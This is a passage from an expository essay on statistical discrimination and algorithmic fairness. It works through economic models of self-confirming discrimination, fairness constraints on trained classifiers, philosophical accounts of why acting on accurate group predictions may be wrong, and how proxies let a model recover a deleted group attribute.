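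Coate and Loury also give a general condition under which every outcome that satisfies the quota is equal. The condition is that a stricter standard always lowers the share of a group that the employer places, even after workers have adjusted. The example breaks this condition. Accepting all unclear results puts 81% of a group in the skilled job. If the employer also places a third of those who fail, so many fewer people qualify that the share drops to 75%. If he places two-thirds of them, the share returns to 81%. Two very different standards therefore produce the same placement rate, and a regulator who looks only at that rate cannot tell them apart. In a second 1993 paper, in which employers are also prejudiced, Coate and Loury found that gradually rising targets may be more likely to eliminate disparities than requiring proportional representation immediately.

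Malaysia may be an example of the perverse effect. From 1970, its New Economic Policy in effect reserved relatively well-paid public-sector jobs for Malays, but the wage gap between Malays and Chinese, which had been narrowing, seems to have widened again. Hanming Fang and Peter Norman (2006) built a model in which public employers do not reward the skill that private firms want, so people with a better chance of a public job have less reason to acquire it. The group shut out of those jobs can then earn more. The model shows that this explanation is consistent, but many other things changed in Malaysia after 1970.

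### When one group's training lowers the other's

In Coate and Loury's model, neither group's outcome affects the other's. Group A would lose nothing if group B reached the better outcome, so the model cannot explain why dominant groups have so often fought to keep others out of good jobs. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, let firms compete for workers and assume that production requires both skilled and simple work. When more of group A qualifies, skilled labour becomes more plentiful. Another skilled worker then adds less to output, and another worker doing simple work adds more, so members of group B have less to gain from qualifying. The same change in pay reduces group A's incentive to qualify, but employers now also trust a good test result from group A more, which can outweigh that reduction.

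In the main example, the groups are equally large and the test is right two-thirds of the time. A tenth of workers would qualify even without a reward.

| | Equal outcome: both groups | Unequal outcome: group A | Unequal outcome: group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who qualify | 27% | 55% | 10% |
| Wage after a good test result | 0.380 | 0.576 | 0.307 |
| Wage after a poor test result | 0.279 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
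| Average wage minus cost of qualifying | 0.320 | 0.416 | 0.309 |

Firms put all of group B in the simple job, where test results don't affect pay, so its members have no reason to qualify. They cannot change this by raising their expectations together, because not qualifying remains their best response as long as group A behaves as it does. Group A is 30% better off than under equality, so it has a reason to resist change.

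The average over everyone is also higher in the unequal outcome, at 0.36 compared with 0.32. Firms put fewer workers in the wrong job when most of the qualified people belong to one recognizable group. Someone who judged the two outcomes only by total income would therefore choose the one with discrimination.

Competition can still break the pattern when group A is small. Skilled labour is then so scarce that firms want to try members of group B in skilled jobs, even though few of them are qualified. In the example, this happens when group A is less than about 21% of the workforce. Only a law against hiring group B for those jobs could then preserve the gap, and exclusive access to them is worth most to a small group. Moro and Norman suggest this as an explanation for apartheid-like legislation.

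They had already examined quotas with competitive wages in a 2003 paper, which Fang and Moro describe. A quota directly gives members of group B more reason to qualify, but it also changes pay. In the simple job, firms now pay members of group B less than they produce and members of group A more. The quota can leave group B worse off unless it leads many more of the group's members to qualify. In this simplified setting, combining a quota with equal average pay for the two groups within each job would lead to equality, but it is unclear whether anyone could do this in a more complicated economy.

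### Cashiers in French supermarkets

All these models assume that the way employers treat people affects how well those people perform. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente, 2017) found such an effect among newly hired cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days, and the chain's scheduling made the pairings close to random. The researchers gave the managers an Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task meant to measure how readily a person connects a group with negative ideas. They compared each cashier's work under more and less biased managers, using the chain's records of attendance and activity at the till.

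Minority cashiers, mostly of North African or sub-Saharan African origin, did worse on days with a more biased manager, but majority cashiers did not. When the manager's bias was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers' absence rate, usually below 2%, rose by over a percentage point. They also scanned items 1% to 2% more slowly and took longer between customers. The likely reason is that biased managers spent less time with minority cashiers, who then made less effort.

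Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well on average, so comparing their averages would not have revealed a problem. But under unbiased managers, minority cashiers clearly outperformed majority cashiers. According to the estimates, removing the bias would have moved the average minority cashier from near the middle of the performance ranking to about the 80th percentile. The chain may have held minority applicants to a higher standard because it expected them to perform as they did under its existing managers.

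The study is good evidence that treatment changes performance, because workers were assigned to managers largely by chance. But it covers only part of Arrow's circle, since it measures effort during a shift and not the decision to acquire a skill years earlier. The managers' bias was also closer to prejudice than to a correct estimate of a group's average.

### Retraining on outcomes the system shaped

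A trained model can replace the employer in Coate and Loury's example with nothing else changed. Suppose it is trained on records of last year's workers that list each worker's group, test result and whether they were qualified. The model learns that an unclear result means an 86% chance of being qualified in group A and a 67% chance in group B. With a threshold of 75%, it accepts group A applicants with unclear results and rejects group B applicants with the same results. The next workers respond as the previous ones did, so the new records look like the old ones and retraining changes nothing.

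Computer scientists call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes what it predicts, and a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) contrasts stable models with a rule that a designer chooses knowing how people will respond. In the example, accepting group B's unclear results and refusing them are both stable. If the first model's base rate for group B is below 60%, the next model's will be 50%, and if it is above 60%, the next model's will be 75%. Either resulting model will be calibrated on fresh data every year, so testing its accuracy cannot show that the other outcome was possible.

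In practice the records are less complete, since an employer learns how well people do a skilled job only if he gives it to them. The 100 members of group B who got the skilled job had all passed the test, and all are qualified. Of the 325 members of group A who got it, 300 (92%) are qualified. Group B's employees look better than group A's because they faced a stricter standard. Roland Fryer (2007) called a similar reversal "belief flipping," according to Fang and Moro. He showed that an employer who discriminates against a group when hiring may later favour that group's hires when deciding on promotions.

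These records contain nobody from group B with an unclear result, and those are the people the employer has to decide about. A model's prediction for them therefore depends on an assumption. Assuming they resemble group A's workers with unclear results gives them an 86% chance, which is too high at first. But the employer will then accept them, and the figure will become correct once workers respond. If the assumed chance is 67% instead, the employer will refuse them and never collect the evidence that might change his mind.

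Accepting some people at random to see how they do, the usual remedy for missing outcomes, would not help here. The employer would find that 67% of group B's unclear workers are qualified, which is below the threshold and so would support refusing them. To find out how group B would respond to better treatment, he has to announce the new policy before people decide whether to qualify, and keep to it while he loses money on the first workers he accepts under it. One employer among many would have little effect on what workers expect, and his competitors could also hire the newly qualified workers.

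Lawrence Blume (2006) modeled firms that learn from their own placements and from occasional experiments. Fang and Moro report that, for any given set of parameter values, one equilibrium usually prevails in the long run, but it can be discriminatory. In a 2009 model by Jonathan Levin, discrimination can persist for a long time even after the government gives the disadvantaged group better access to resources.

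### Giving both groups the same reason to qualify

An auditor can read a trained model's predicted probabilities but can't inspect what a human employer believes about an applicant. *The Impact of Equal Opportunity on Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2023) adds this possibility to Coate and Loury's model. The regulator requires the firm to satisfy equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) and can check this using the trained model's predictions, without knowing anyone's costs or the firm's profits.

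Zhu proves that every equilibrium under this requirement treats the groups equally. Whatever true positive rate the firm chooses, it profits most by accepting the workers whose results are most common among the qualified relative to the unqualified. In the model, results are equally informative in both groups, so the same true positive rate requires the same cutoff, which gives the same false positive rate. Qualifying then raises everyone's chances of being accepted by the same amount, so equal shares of the two groups qualify. Once they do, the firm would treat the groups equally even without the rule, so the regulator can lift it.

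In the numerical example, the firm must now accept unclear results from both groups or from neither. With 400 workers in each group, it earned 325 before the rule. It would now earn 275 by accepting unclear results and 250 by refusing them, so it accepts them, and its profit falls by 50 at first. But 75% of group B then qualifies, and the firm's profit rises to 450. Unlike a quota, the rule gives the firm no reason to place people who fail the test, because none of them is qualified and placing them would not raise the true positive rate.

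The theorem guarantees equality but not a good outcome. If group A made up less than 40% of workers in the example, the firm would do better to turn down everyone with an unclear result. Group A's qualified share would then fall to 50%, and group B would gain nothing. Zhu requires only that the difference in placement rates narrow at first, which can happen if the higher rate falls.

Removing group membership from the data does not have the same effect. Zhu gives an example in which another recorded trait reveals the group almost perfectly, and the firm ends up discriminating through that trait. Removal also leaves the regulator worse off, because markets with and without discrimination can produce identical group-blind records, and no rule based on those records alone can work in both.

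Zhu's result depends on the evidence being equally informative in both groups. Suppose the true positive rate is 80% in both, but the false positive rate is 20% in group A and 40% in group B because the test is worse for group B. Equal opportunity holds, yet qualifying raises a worker's chances by 60 percentage points in group A and only 40 in group B. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) allow the quality of the evidence to differ and arrive at the stricter condition, equalized odds. They assume that people's preferences do not depend on their group and that there are only two possible decisions. Under these assumptions, equalized odds holds exactly when nobody who knows the rule but has not yet been judged by it would rather belong to the other group.

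The same incentive produces equal base rates only if the groups face the same costs. Suppose qualifying costs up to 1.5 in group B instead of 1, perhaps because its schools are worse. If unclear results are accepted from everyone, 75% of group A will qualify but only half of group B. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) shows how to close such a gap. The method first equalizes the error rates, if necessary by adding randomness to some decisions. It then adjusts the stakes, meaning what a person gains or loses from the decision, until both groups behave alike. Here, that means raising group B's wage gain from 1 to 1.5. The groups then have the same base rate and error rates, and those selected from each are equally likely to be qualified.

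The drawback is that two people in the same job receive different pay because they belong to different groups. Penn and Patty compare this difference in pay to fines that rise with income and benefits that depend on need. They do not recommend it, and they show that the conflict does not always arise. When the groups have the same costs and equally good evidence, as in Coate and Loury's model, equal stakes are enough.

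### Accuracy can reward the wrong behaviour

The employers and models above take people's behaviour as given. Knowing how people will respond might help a designer avoid a bad equilibrium, but it can make matters worse if the designer's only goal is accuracy, because one way to predict people well is to make them more alike.

Penn and Patty (2025) give an example in which people decide whether to comply with some requirement. Complying lowers a person's payoff by 0.5 on average, and the reward for being classified as compliant is worth 4. The system classifies people using a noisy score that tends to be higher for those who comply. Among rules that reward high scores, the most accurate one classifies 85% of people correctly, and 91% of people comply. A rule that rewards only very low scores classifies 87% correctly, but only 7% comply, fewer than the 16% who would comply with no reward. Under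 this rule, complying lowers a person's chance of the reward, so almost nobody complies, and the system is usually right to classify people as non-compliant. An earlier version by Penn (2025), *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*, has a similar example in which the rule that rewards low scores has 80.1% accuracy and 13% compliance, compared with 78.7% accuracy and 81% compliance for the rule that rewards high scores.

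Few lenders or employers would openly reward worse evidence, but an automated search that compared rules by their accuracy after people had adjusted to them would choose this rule. If compliance is harder for one group than another, or the groups' signals differ, the same search could choose rules that encourage compliance in one group and discourage it in the other, even with the same goal for both.

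This happens because accuracy gives equal credit for both kinds of correct decision, so a population of correctly rejected people scores as well as a population of correctly accepted people. Penn and Patty prove that the perverse rule is never the best choice if the designer meets two conditions. First, whatever decision a person receives, the designer must not prefer that the person failed to comply. Second, the designer must not prefer wrong decisions both for people who complied and for people who didn't. Accuracy violates the first condition because, among rejected people, it counts compliance as an error and non-compliance as a success. Maximizing compliance satisfies both conditions, and so does an objective that accepts people only when they are sufficiently likely to have complied and gives no credit for correct rejections.

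## If the prediction is accurate, what is wrong with acting on it?

The employer who considers a bad hire three times as bad as a missed good one hires only when the chance that an applicant is qualified reaches 75%. He rejects all 44 members of group B who passed his test, because only 32 of them (73%) are qualified. Suppose one of these 32 asks why she was rejected. A man from group A with the same test result got the job, because 86% of those who pass in his group are qualified. The employer has nothing against her and even thinks she is probably qualified, and his figures are correct, so it is not obvious what he has done wrong.

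Many institutions act on group predictions. Starr (2023) describes diagnostic algorithms that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms, and courts that calculate damages from actuarial figures specific to race and sex. People object less to other uses. Car insurers have long charged young men more than young women because young men have more accidents, and a doctor will worry more about chest pain in a patient of 70 than in one of 25. A good account of what is wrong with rejecting the applicant should also explain whether the insurer and the doctor are doing something wrong.

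### Every judgement generalizes

Perhaps nothing is wrong. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended decisions based on sound generalizations in a 2003 book. In Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), he points out that most people accept such decisions when an insurer sets their premium. A law-journal review of the book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, lists three of his reasons: generalizations are often as accurate as individual assessments, they are cheaper, and people tend to regard the resulting decisions as more uniform and fair.

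His more fundamental point is that individual assessments are generalizations too. Even if the employer judged the applicant by her test and ignored her group, passing would be evidence of her ability only because most people who pass are qualified. The employer also rejects 12 qualified members of group A who failed the test, because of how other people with the same result turned out. Anyone who accepts those rejections but objects to hers needs a reason other than that the generalization has exceptions.

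If Schauer is right, her rejection is one of the mistakes that any workable rule makes, and the employer should use whichever rule makes the fewest or least serious ones. It is less clear that such a rule benefits everyone. Using group membership saves the employer only 4 units and denies 32 qualified people a job. When an insurer prices risk accurately, safer drivers at least pay less. The employer's savings help others only if he passes them on, for example in lower prices.

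Schauer thought that decision-makers should sometimes be barred from using accurate generalizations. He explained the ban on sex discrimination as "mandated underuse of gender-based generalizations" (quoted in Eidelson 2021, *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*), which makes up for people's tendency to exaggerate such generalizations and rely on them too often. That tendency is a good reason to restrain human employers, who often have the facts wrong, but it hardly applies to a model trained on correct and representative records. Anyone who still objects to the model's decision needs a reason that doesn't depend on error.

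### Treating people as individuals

Wilfried Hinsch's *Differences That Make a Difference* (2022) describes an employer who passes over an ambitious, well-qualified young woman because women leave their jobs more often than men to raise children or support a spouse. "Don't judge me by my group!" she tells him. If she means that he should not generalize at all, she is asking for the impossible. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in 2011 that treating someone as an individual instead means, roughly, using all the relevant information about her that is reasonably available. An employer can do this while using statistics about her group, and an employer who uses no such statistics still fails to do it if, for instance, he doesn't read her references.

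Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases the requirement on autonomy, the capacity to shape one's own life. A decision-maker should give reasonable weight to the available evidence of how a person has used that capacity, and should not treat her choices as though her group had made them for her. Eidelson agrees that a decision-maker can do this and still generalize. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), he argues that inferences from race need not be disrespectful and that respect sometimes requires them. For example, an employer who ignores the obstacles that people of an applicant's race usually face might underrate what she has achieved.

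These accounts help the rejected applicant less than one might expect. Her test result raised the employer's estimate of her chance of being qualified from 40% to 73%, so he has given weight to what she did. If he can't learn anything more at a reasonable cost, he has treated her as an individual and may still reject her.

If he can learn more, he should. Suppose he offers a second test that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are unrelated to the first test's. Because she is qualified, she has an 80% chance of passing again, and 91% of the members of group B who pass both tests are qualified, well above his threshold. Likewise, an insurer who relies on a man's sex should look at his driving record if it is available, and a doctor who decides from a patient's age should examine her. A designer who accepts this account will therefore add inputs about the individual and need not remove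 group membership as an input.

### Counting the harm

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that wrongful discrimination is wrong because it harms people. In *Born Free and Equal* (2013), he counts a harm as worse when it falls on someone who is already badly off, and he also considers what people deserve. A single refusal may do little damage, since the applicant can try elsewhere. But in *Private Discrimination* (2006), he observes that many such acts together can matter as much as a discriminatory law. If every employer in a town uses similar records and the same threshold, applying elsewhere won't help.

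A designer can take this harm into account by changing the threshold. Let a be the cost of a bad hire and b the cost of missing a good one, as before, and let h be the value of the job to the applicant, measured in the same units as the employer's losses. Hiring someone whose probability of being qualified is p then has an expected cost of (1 − p)a − h, and turning that person away costs pb, so hiring is better when

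p > (a − h) / (a + b).

If a is 3 and b is 1, the applicant should get the job when h is more than about 0.09, meaning the job has to be worth to her only about a tenth of what the employer loses by missing a good worker. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off would lower the threshold further. The formula applies only if hiring her doesn't take the job from someone else. If the number of places is fixed, the designer must also count what the displaced applicant loses.

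On this account, the employer in the example acts wrongly because he saves so little. The insurer may usually charge young men more, unless the higher premiums leave drivers on low incomes unable to afford to drive. The doctor may also use age where that leads to better treatment, because the patient benefits from the accurate prediction. In hiring, the prediction benefits the employer and harms the applicant. A hospital that uses the doctor's prediction to ration treatment is more like the employer.

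One difficulty is that the account makes the wrong depend on what happens afterwards. If the applicant finds a better job the following week, she has lost little and so has little to complain about, though many people would say the employer treated her just as badly. Eidelson also doubts that concern for the badly off can explain why there are rules specifically against discrimination by race or sex, since it would count equally against requiring a school diploma, which also tends to exclude poorer people. And an employer might help the worst off more by hiring as accurately as possible and giving them the money he saves, because they seldom have the borderline qualifications that would get them hired under a more lenient rule. In the example, though, he would have only 4 units to give away in exchange for 44 jobs.

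### When inequality follows race

Eidelson thinks the main harm is what he calls patterned inequality, which exists when a group that people readily recognize is overrepresented among the worse off. An equally large gap between rich and poor would do less damage if it were unrelated to race. Once race predicts skill, the self-confirming cycle of Arrow's model can begin. Segregated neighbourhoods and social networks concentrate the losses, so each person's failure also reduces the chances of friends and relatives. Stigma then makes the rest of society less sympathetic. Eidelson contrasts the reaction to crack cocaine in Black communities with the later reaction to opioids in white ones.

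This objection would apply even to an employer who could see the future and always chose the people who would perform best. Members of a disadvantaged group would be underrepresented among those people because disadvantage really does lower performance. An employer who relies on predictions and picks the candidates who seem most certain to succeed will choose even fewer members of the group. The group's strongest candidates tend to have less in common with other top performers, so their success is harder to predict.

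The remedy is to distribute outcomes differently. Eidelson cites a group of computer scientists and economists who advise decision-makers who care about the make-up of the selected group to keep the most accurate estimates but use them differently, for example by setting different thresholds. He acknowledges that if a bank lent to more Black applicants by relaxing its criteria, and many of them then defaulted and lost their homes, the pattern might get worse. In that case his argument would favour the stricter criteria.

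The account easily distinguishes race in hiring from sex in car insurance, since higher premiums for young men do not add to a pattern that keeps men at the bottom of society. But on this account, the rejected applicant has a claim mainly because hiring her would help change the pattern. She may feel that this misses her complaint that the employer wronged her. Eidelson accepts that discrimination often wrongs the person as well, and uses the argument about patterns to explain a different part of what is objectionable about it.

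### Demeaning people and compounding injustice

Deborah Hellman, a law professor, has proposed two explanations of how the applicant herself might be wronged. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008), she argues that it is wrong to draw distinctions that demean people, or treat them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on its meaning in a particular society, so a decision-maker can demean someone without intending to. On this view, demanding stronger evidence from Black applicants than from white ones can demean them because Black people have long been treated as inferior. Charging young men more for insurance has no similar history behind it. Using age in a diagnosis is usually harmless, but a hospital that decided its old patients weren't worth treating would demean them.

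The obvious remedy is to remove group membership from the inputs. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2020) thinks explicit classification by race or sex is more likely to demean than a neutral rule with unequal effects. But an input's social meaning is harder to determine when it is one of hundreds in a model and nobody outside the company knows about it.

Hellman's other explanation concerns the history behind the prediction. In her terms, someone compounds an injustice if he acts because of the injustice or its immediate effects and so makes the harm greater or more lasting. One of her examples is Amy, whose partner abuses her. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, and even more so if they leave, so a life insurer that predicts accurately will charge Amy more for being a victim. Another example is Aliyah, who lacks the skills employers want because the state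 divided money unjustly and left her schools poor. An employer who rejects her for lack of skill did not cause the injustice, but he chooses which criteria to use and knows where some of the differences in skill come from.

Better data do not remove this problem. If biased managers underrated women, a more accurate record of the women's work will correct the error. But Amy really does face a higher risk, and a better model will only measure it more precisely. Replacing one predictor with another is not enough either. In a third example, a lender stops using salary because discrimination has held down the pay of many Black workers. Credit history, health and marital status turn out to predict repayment too, but discrimination can affect all of these. Hellman wants researchers to look for predictors that injustice has affected less. If good ones exist, the lender will lose little accuracy by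 using them. If the lender loses a lot, the loss shows how much of the old model's accuracy depended on compounding injustice.

Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice is a reason against an action, and that other reasons may outweigh it. Someone with an abusive partner may leave him even if he became abusive because he had been abused himself. In hiring and lending, she says, the principle may make a difference only for applicants just below the cutoff. She thinks it is a strong enough reason for the insurer not to charge Amy more, but an insurer that refrained alone would lose customers to its competitors, so a law may be necessary. Forty-two American states have banned at least some insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence, according to a 2015 article she cites.

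Whether the applicant from group B has a complaint depends largely on why only 40% of her group is qualified. If the reason is unjust schooling that she also went through, rejecting her adds to the injustice she suffered. Hers is also a marginal case, since hiring all 44 would leave the employer only 4 units worse off. If the difference has an innocent cause, she has no complaint under Hellman's principle, though Hellman does not rule out a similar duty towards victims of mere misfortune. The employer can't learn the cause from his records. Hellman replies that he must act on the best evidence he has, and that he has more reason to hire her the more likely it is that injustice caused the difference.

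Eidelson's counterexample resembles the applicant's situation. A wealthy recent immigrant from Africa, who has suffered little racial injustice, loses an opportunity because of an accurate generalization about Black candidates. The decision can't worsen an earlier injustice to her if there was hardly any, yet it seems just as objectionable. Eidelson concludes that such a decision bothers us partly because it expresses a willingness to profit from injustice as though it were acceptable. The example is a problem for Hellman because an accurate group estimate often harms people who escaped the group's disadvantage. Hellman could answer that many qualified members of group B did suffer the injustice and overcame it, so rejecting them still adds to it.

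Lippert-Rasmussen makes a different objection in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*. He argues that people find the duty not to compound injustice appealing partly because they confuse it with another duty. According to Eidelson, he also distinguishes it from a duty not to cause further harm to people who are unjustly worse off. That simpler duty would also protect Amy, whatever the insurer's reason. The two duties differ when someone does harm without taking advantage of the injustice. In Hellman's example, an entrepreneur opens a shop near a competitor weakened by a robbery. If the robbery played no part in his decision, he makes its effects worse without compounding the injustice.

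### Freedom and standing

In *Faces of Inequality* (2020), the philosopher and legal scholar Sophia Moreau describes three ways in which discrimination fails to treat people as the equals of others, and she thinks it is a mistake to look for a single wrong. Discrimination can mark a group as inferior and keep it in a lower social position. It can take away what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to decide how to live without having to count one's race or sex as a drawback. It can also deny people a basic good, which the chapter *A Pluralist Answer to the Question of Inequality* defines as something a particular person needs in order to be, and to be seen as, an equal in her society.

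All three complaints may apply to the applicant, even though the employer's estimate is accurate. If group B already has a low status, holding its members to a stricter standard confirms that status. When she decides whether to train for this kind of work, she has to consider how employers will judge her group, while the man from group A can think about his talents and interests. And if she can't get skilled work anywhere, she may lack something she needs to be an equal.

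Moreau's account also allows for the same practice affecting people differently. A higher premium may be a minor annoyance to a young man in a city but keep one in a village without buses out of work. Age is unusual because everyone who lives long enough belongs to every age group in turn, so using it need not give anyone a permanently lower status. But refusing an old patient treatment she needs could still deny her a basic good.

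A critic might say that all three wrongs are harms to people's interests, which would make the theory a harm-based account with a longer list of harms. Moreau can reply that she is not adding up interests, because someone denied equal standing has a complaint even if others gain more than that person loses. The theory is difficult to apply because the three wrongs need different remedies. Removing group membership from the inputs may restore deliberative freedom, but it won't provide a basic good to someone whom the new rule also rejects. To address that, the designer has to look at who ends up without the good.

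### Can an accurate belief wrong someone?

These accounts mostly criticize the employer's actions, but some philosophers think the problem starts with his beliefs. *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler 2011) begins with an exercise from a CIA manual. In an area where 85% of the fighter planes are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian, a pilot who identifies fighters correctly 80% of the time reports a Cambodian one. Out of 100 planes, he would report 29 as Cambodian, but only 12 of those would be, so the probability that he is right is 41%. Many people ignore the base rate and answer 80%.

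Gendler then tells a story about the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, he hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he had been the first Black member. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black and very few of its members were, so her guess that he was an attendant was consistent with the base rate. Gendler suggests that it may even have been rational.

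People who dislike such inferences often refuse to consider the figures. In experiments by Philip Tetlock and his colleagues that Gendler describes, participants accepted higher insurance premiums in riskier neighbourhoods, but most of them, especially liberals, rejected the same figures once they learned that risk was correlated with the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. Gendler counts this as a loss of knowledge. She argues that people who do take in the figures are harmed in another way, because they have to suppress associations that they reject. White students who more readily linked Black faces with negative words did worse on a test of concentration after talking to a Black experimenter. She concludes that people in a racially divided society apparently cannot be "both rational and equitable."

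*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) replies that these drawbacks are avoidable. People may absorb an association without activating it every time, and they can change their immediate surroundings to keep it inactive. In any case, suppressing an association takes effort for people but not for a trained model, which loses accuracy only if it ignores useful information.

Gendler mentions a way to avoid that loss. She allows that an insurer could take the correlation with race into account, then discount it when setting premiums, to share the cost of racial inequality. The insurer would lose no information, because the estimate and the decision are separate, as they were for the employer's threshold. Acting fairly can still do harm. Gendler quotes a 2001 estimate that giving innocent people of every race the same risk of conviction would lead to about 1,900 more murders a year.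 But this harm would come from acting fairly, and it does not show that fair people must be irrational.

Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong someone even if it fits the evidence. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2018), she considers a person who expects a diner to tip badly because of the diner's race. Basu points out that racism has shaped the world itself, so the evidence may sometimes favour the racist's conclusion. The usual explanation of what is wrong with racist beliefs, that racists distort the facts or reason badly, would not cover those cases. In *Radical Moral Encroachment* (2019), she proposes that the amount of evidence needed to justify a belief rises with the moral stakes, a view philosophers call *moral encroachment*. On this view, a statistic that would justify a guess about the weather may not justify the same degree of confidence about a person's character.

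This view does not cover the employer, because it sets a standard for outright belief and he believes only that the applicant is probably qualified. He rejects her anyway. *Moral Encroachment* (Moss, 2018) extends the idea to degrees of confidence, with racial profiling as its main case. Moss has argued that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics, and that someone who has not ruled this out may lack knowledge even of what is probable. This argument applies to the employer's 73% estimate. But the estimate is still correct for people with the applicant's test result and group, and a model that gave a different one would be less accurate. A designer could follow Moss by leaving the estimate unchanged and requiring more evidence about a person before rejecting her.

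Georgi Gardiner rejects moral encroachment. In Journal Entries' *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment with Georgi Gardiner* (2020), she argues that racist beliefs are irrational because they lack evidence or rest on statistical mistakes, not because they are immoral. Franklin's story supports her. He told the woman that all the attendants were in uniform, and he was not wearing one. However high the base rate, a man without a uniform was not an attendant, so the woman had overlooked the best evidence available. The applicant's case is harder for Gardiner because the employer has overlooked nothing. If the employer wrongs the applicant, the wrong must lie in what he does with the estimate.

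*Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises another problem by describing racial generalizations for which high moral stakes seem to make a belief easier to justify. If they do, high stakes cannot by themselves explain why profiling is wrong, and defenders of moral encroachment need to specify which moral considerations affect justification and whether each makes a belief easier or harder to justify.

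### What a designer should change

Few of these philosophers discuss all three practices, so many of the verdicts below are applications of their principles.

| Account | Race in hiring | Sex in car insurance | Age in medicine | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound generalization (Schauer) | Objectionable where people overuse race | Acceptable | Acceptable | Nothing, if the data are right |
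| Individual treatment | Wrong if the employer ignores other available evidence | Wrong if the insurer ignores the driving record | Wrong if the doctor ignores the patient's condition | Inputs: add evidence about the person |
| Harm | Wrong if applicants lose more than others gain | Usually acceptable | Acceptable if it improves care | Threshold |
| Patterned inequality | Wrong if it deepens the racial pattern | Acceptable | Usually acceptable | Distribution of outcomes |
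| Demeaning treatment | Usually wrong | Acceptable | Wrong if it writes off the old | Inputs: remove the group |
| Compounding injustice | Wrong if injustice explains the gap, unless the cost is too high | Acceptable | Acceptable unless injustice explains the risk | Inputs, target or threshold |
| Freedom and standing (Moreau) | Usually wrong | Wrong if it denies someone a basic good | Wrong if it denies needed care | Inputs or distribution of outcomes |
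| Moral encroachment | Wrong without more evidence about the person | Unclear | Usually acceptable | Evidence required before deciding |

Hellman's principle is the only one here that directly challenges the choice of what to predict. If injustice has left people with fewer skills, she sees a reason not to select for present skill, even when the employer measures it perfectly. An employer might instead try to predict how well applicants would do after six months of training. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, would divide such complaints into those about the fairness of the procedure and those about the justice of the resulting distribution.

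In the hiring example, several remedies lead the employer to hire everyone who passed. If he removes group membership from the model, the model assigns 80% to each of them, which is above his threshold of 75%. He also hires them all if he counts the value of the job to the applicants, or if he gives a little weight to the injustice behind the gap.

Now suppose a bad hire is five times as bad as missing a good one, which raises the threshold to 83%. If the employer considers group membership, he hires those who passed from group A and nobody from group B. If he ignores it, everyone who passed has an 80% chance of being qualified, which is below the threshold, so he hires nobody. The rule no longer singles out group B, which answers the complaint about demeaning treatment, but the applicant still has no job and 48 qualified members of group A are no longer hired.

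The employer would lose an extra 28 units, instead of 4, by hiring her and the 43 others from group B who passed. Someone who counts harm would favour this only if the job were worth at least 0.64 units to each of them, about seven times as much as before. Hellman's reason would also have to outweigh the 28 units, and the applicant is no longer a marginal case. Eidelson would ask whether the change in the racial pattern was worth that loss. If she passed a second test, she would get the job at either threshold, because 91% is above both, but the employer would have to pay for the test.

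## Does it help to hide group membership from the system?

When the employer deletes group membership from his model and keeps his threshold of 75%, the 44 members of group B who passed the test get the job. But that model uses only the test result. Most employers and lenders record many other things about each person, and most of these differ at least slightly between groups.

### How a model recovers a deleted input

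Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and the employer also records whether they live in the north or south of the city. In group A, 90% live in the north, compared with 10% in group B. Within each group, northerners and southerners are equally likely to be qualified and to pass the test.

| Applicants who passed | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| From group A | 504 | 56 |
| From group B | 44 | 396 |
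| Qualified | 464 of 548 (85%) | 336 of 452 (74%) |

A model that receives the test result and the address assigns 85% to northerners who passed and 74% to southerners who passed. The 74% is just below the threshold, so the employer hires 504 people from group A and 44 from group B. If he used group membership directly, he would hire 560 from group A and none from group B. The address helps him only because it is a *proxy*, a permitted input that carries information about group membership.

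A model can infer group membership by combining weak proxies. Suppose each of eleven yes-or-no details predicts a person's group correctly 65% of the time. If the details are unrelated to one another within each group, their majority vote is correct 85% of the time. A flexible model can learn to combine them without being told to, because training favours any combination that lowers the loss. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) describes the extreme case, in which the group z can be computed exactly from the other inputs x, so that z = g(x). Any rule f(x, z) that uses the group can then be replaced by f(x, g(x)), which makes the same decisions without taking z as an input.

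One response is to delete the proxies as well. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) questions whether anyone can say which inputs are proxies. Nearly every input in common use is at least partly correlated with group membership, and some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, may be legitimate grounds for a decision. Legal definitions of a proxy tend to depend on intent. American officials used literacy tests until the 1960s to keep Black citizens from voting, and the purpose was clear even though the tests did not mention race. Looking for intent helps little with a model that picked up a correlation nobody intended it to use. In the hiring example, even the test result is correlated with group membership, since 56% of group A and 44% of group B pass. An employer who deleted everything correlated with group membership would have no evidence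 left, so he would give every applicant a 50% chance and hire nobody.

### When deletion harms the group it should protect

A model that can't distinguish two groups gives both an estimate between the ones it would give each separately. That helps group B in the hiring example, because its members who passed are less often qualified than the other group's, but it hurts a group whose members are better risks than other people with the same data.

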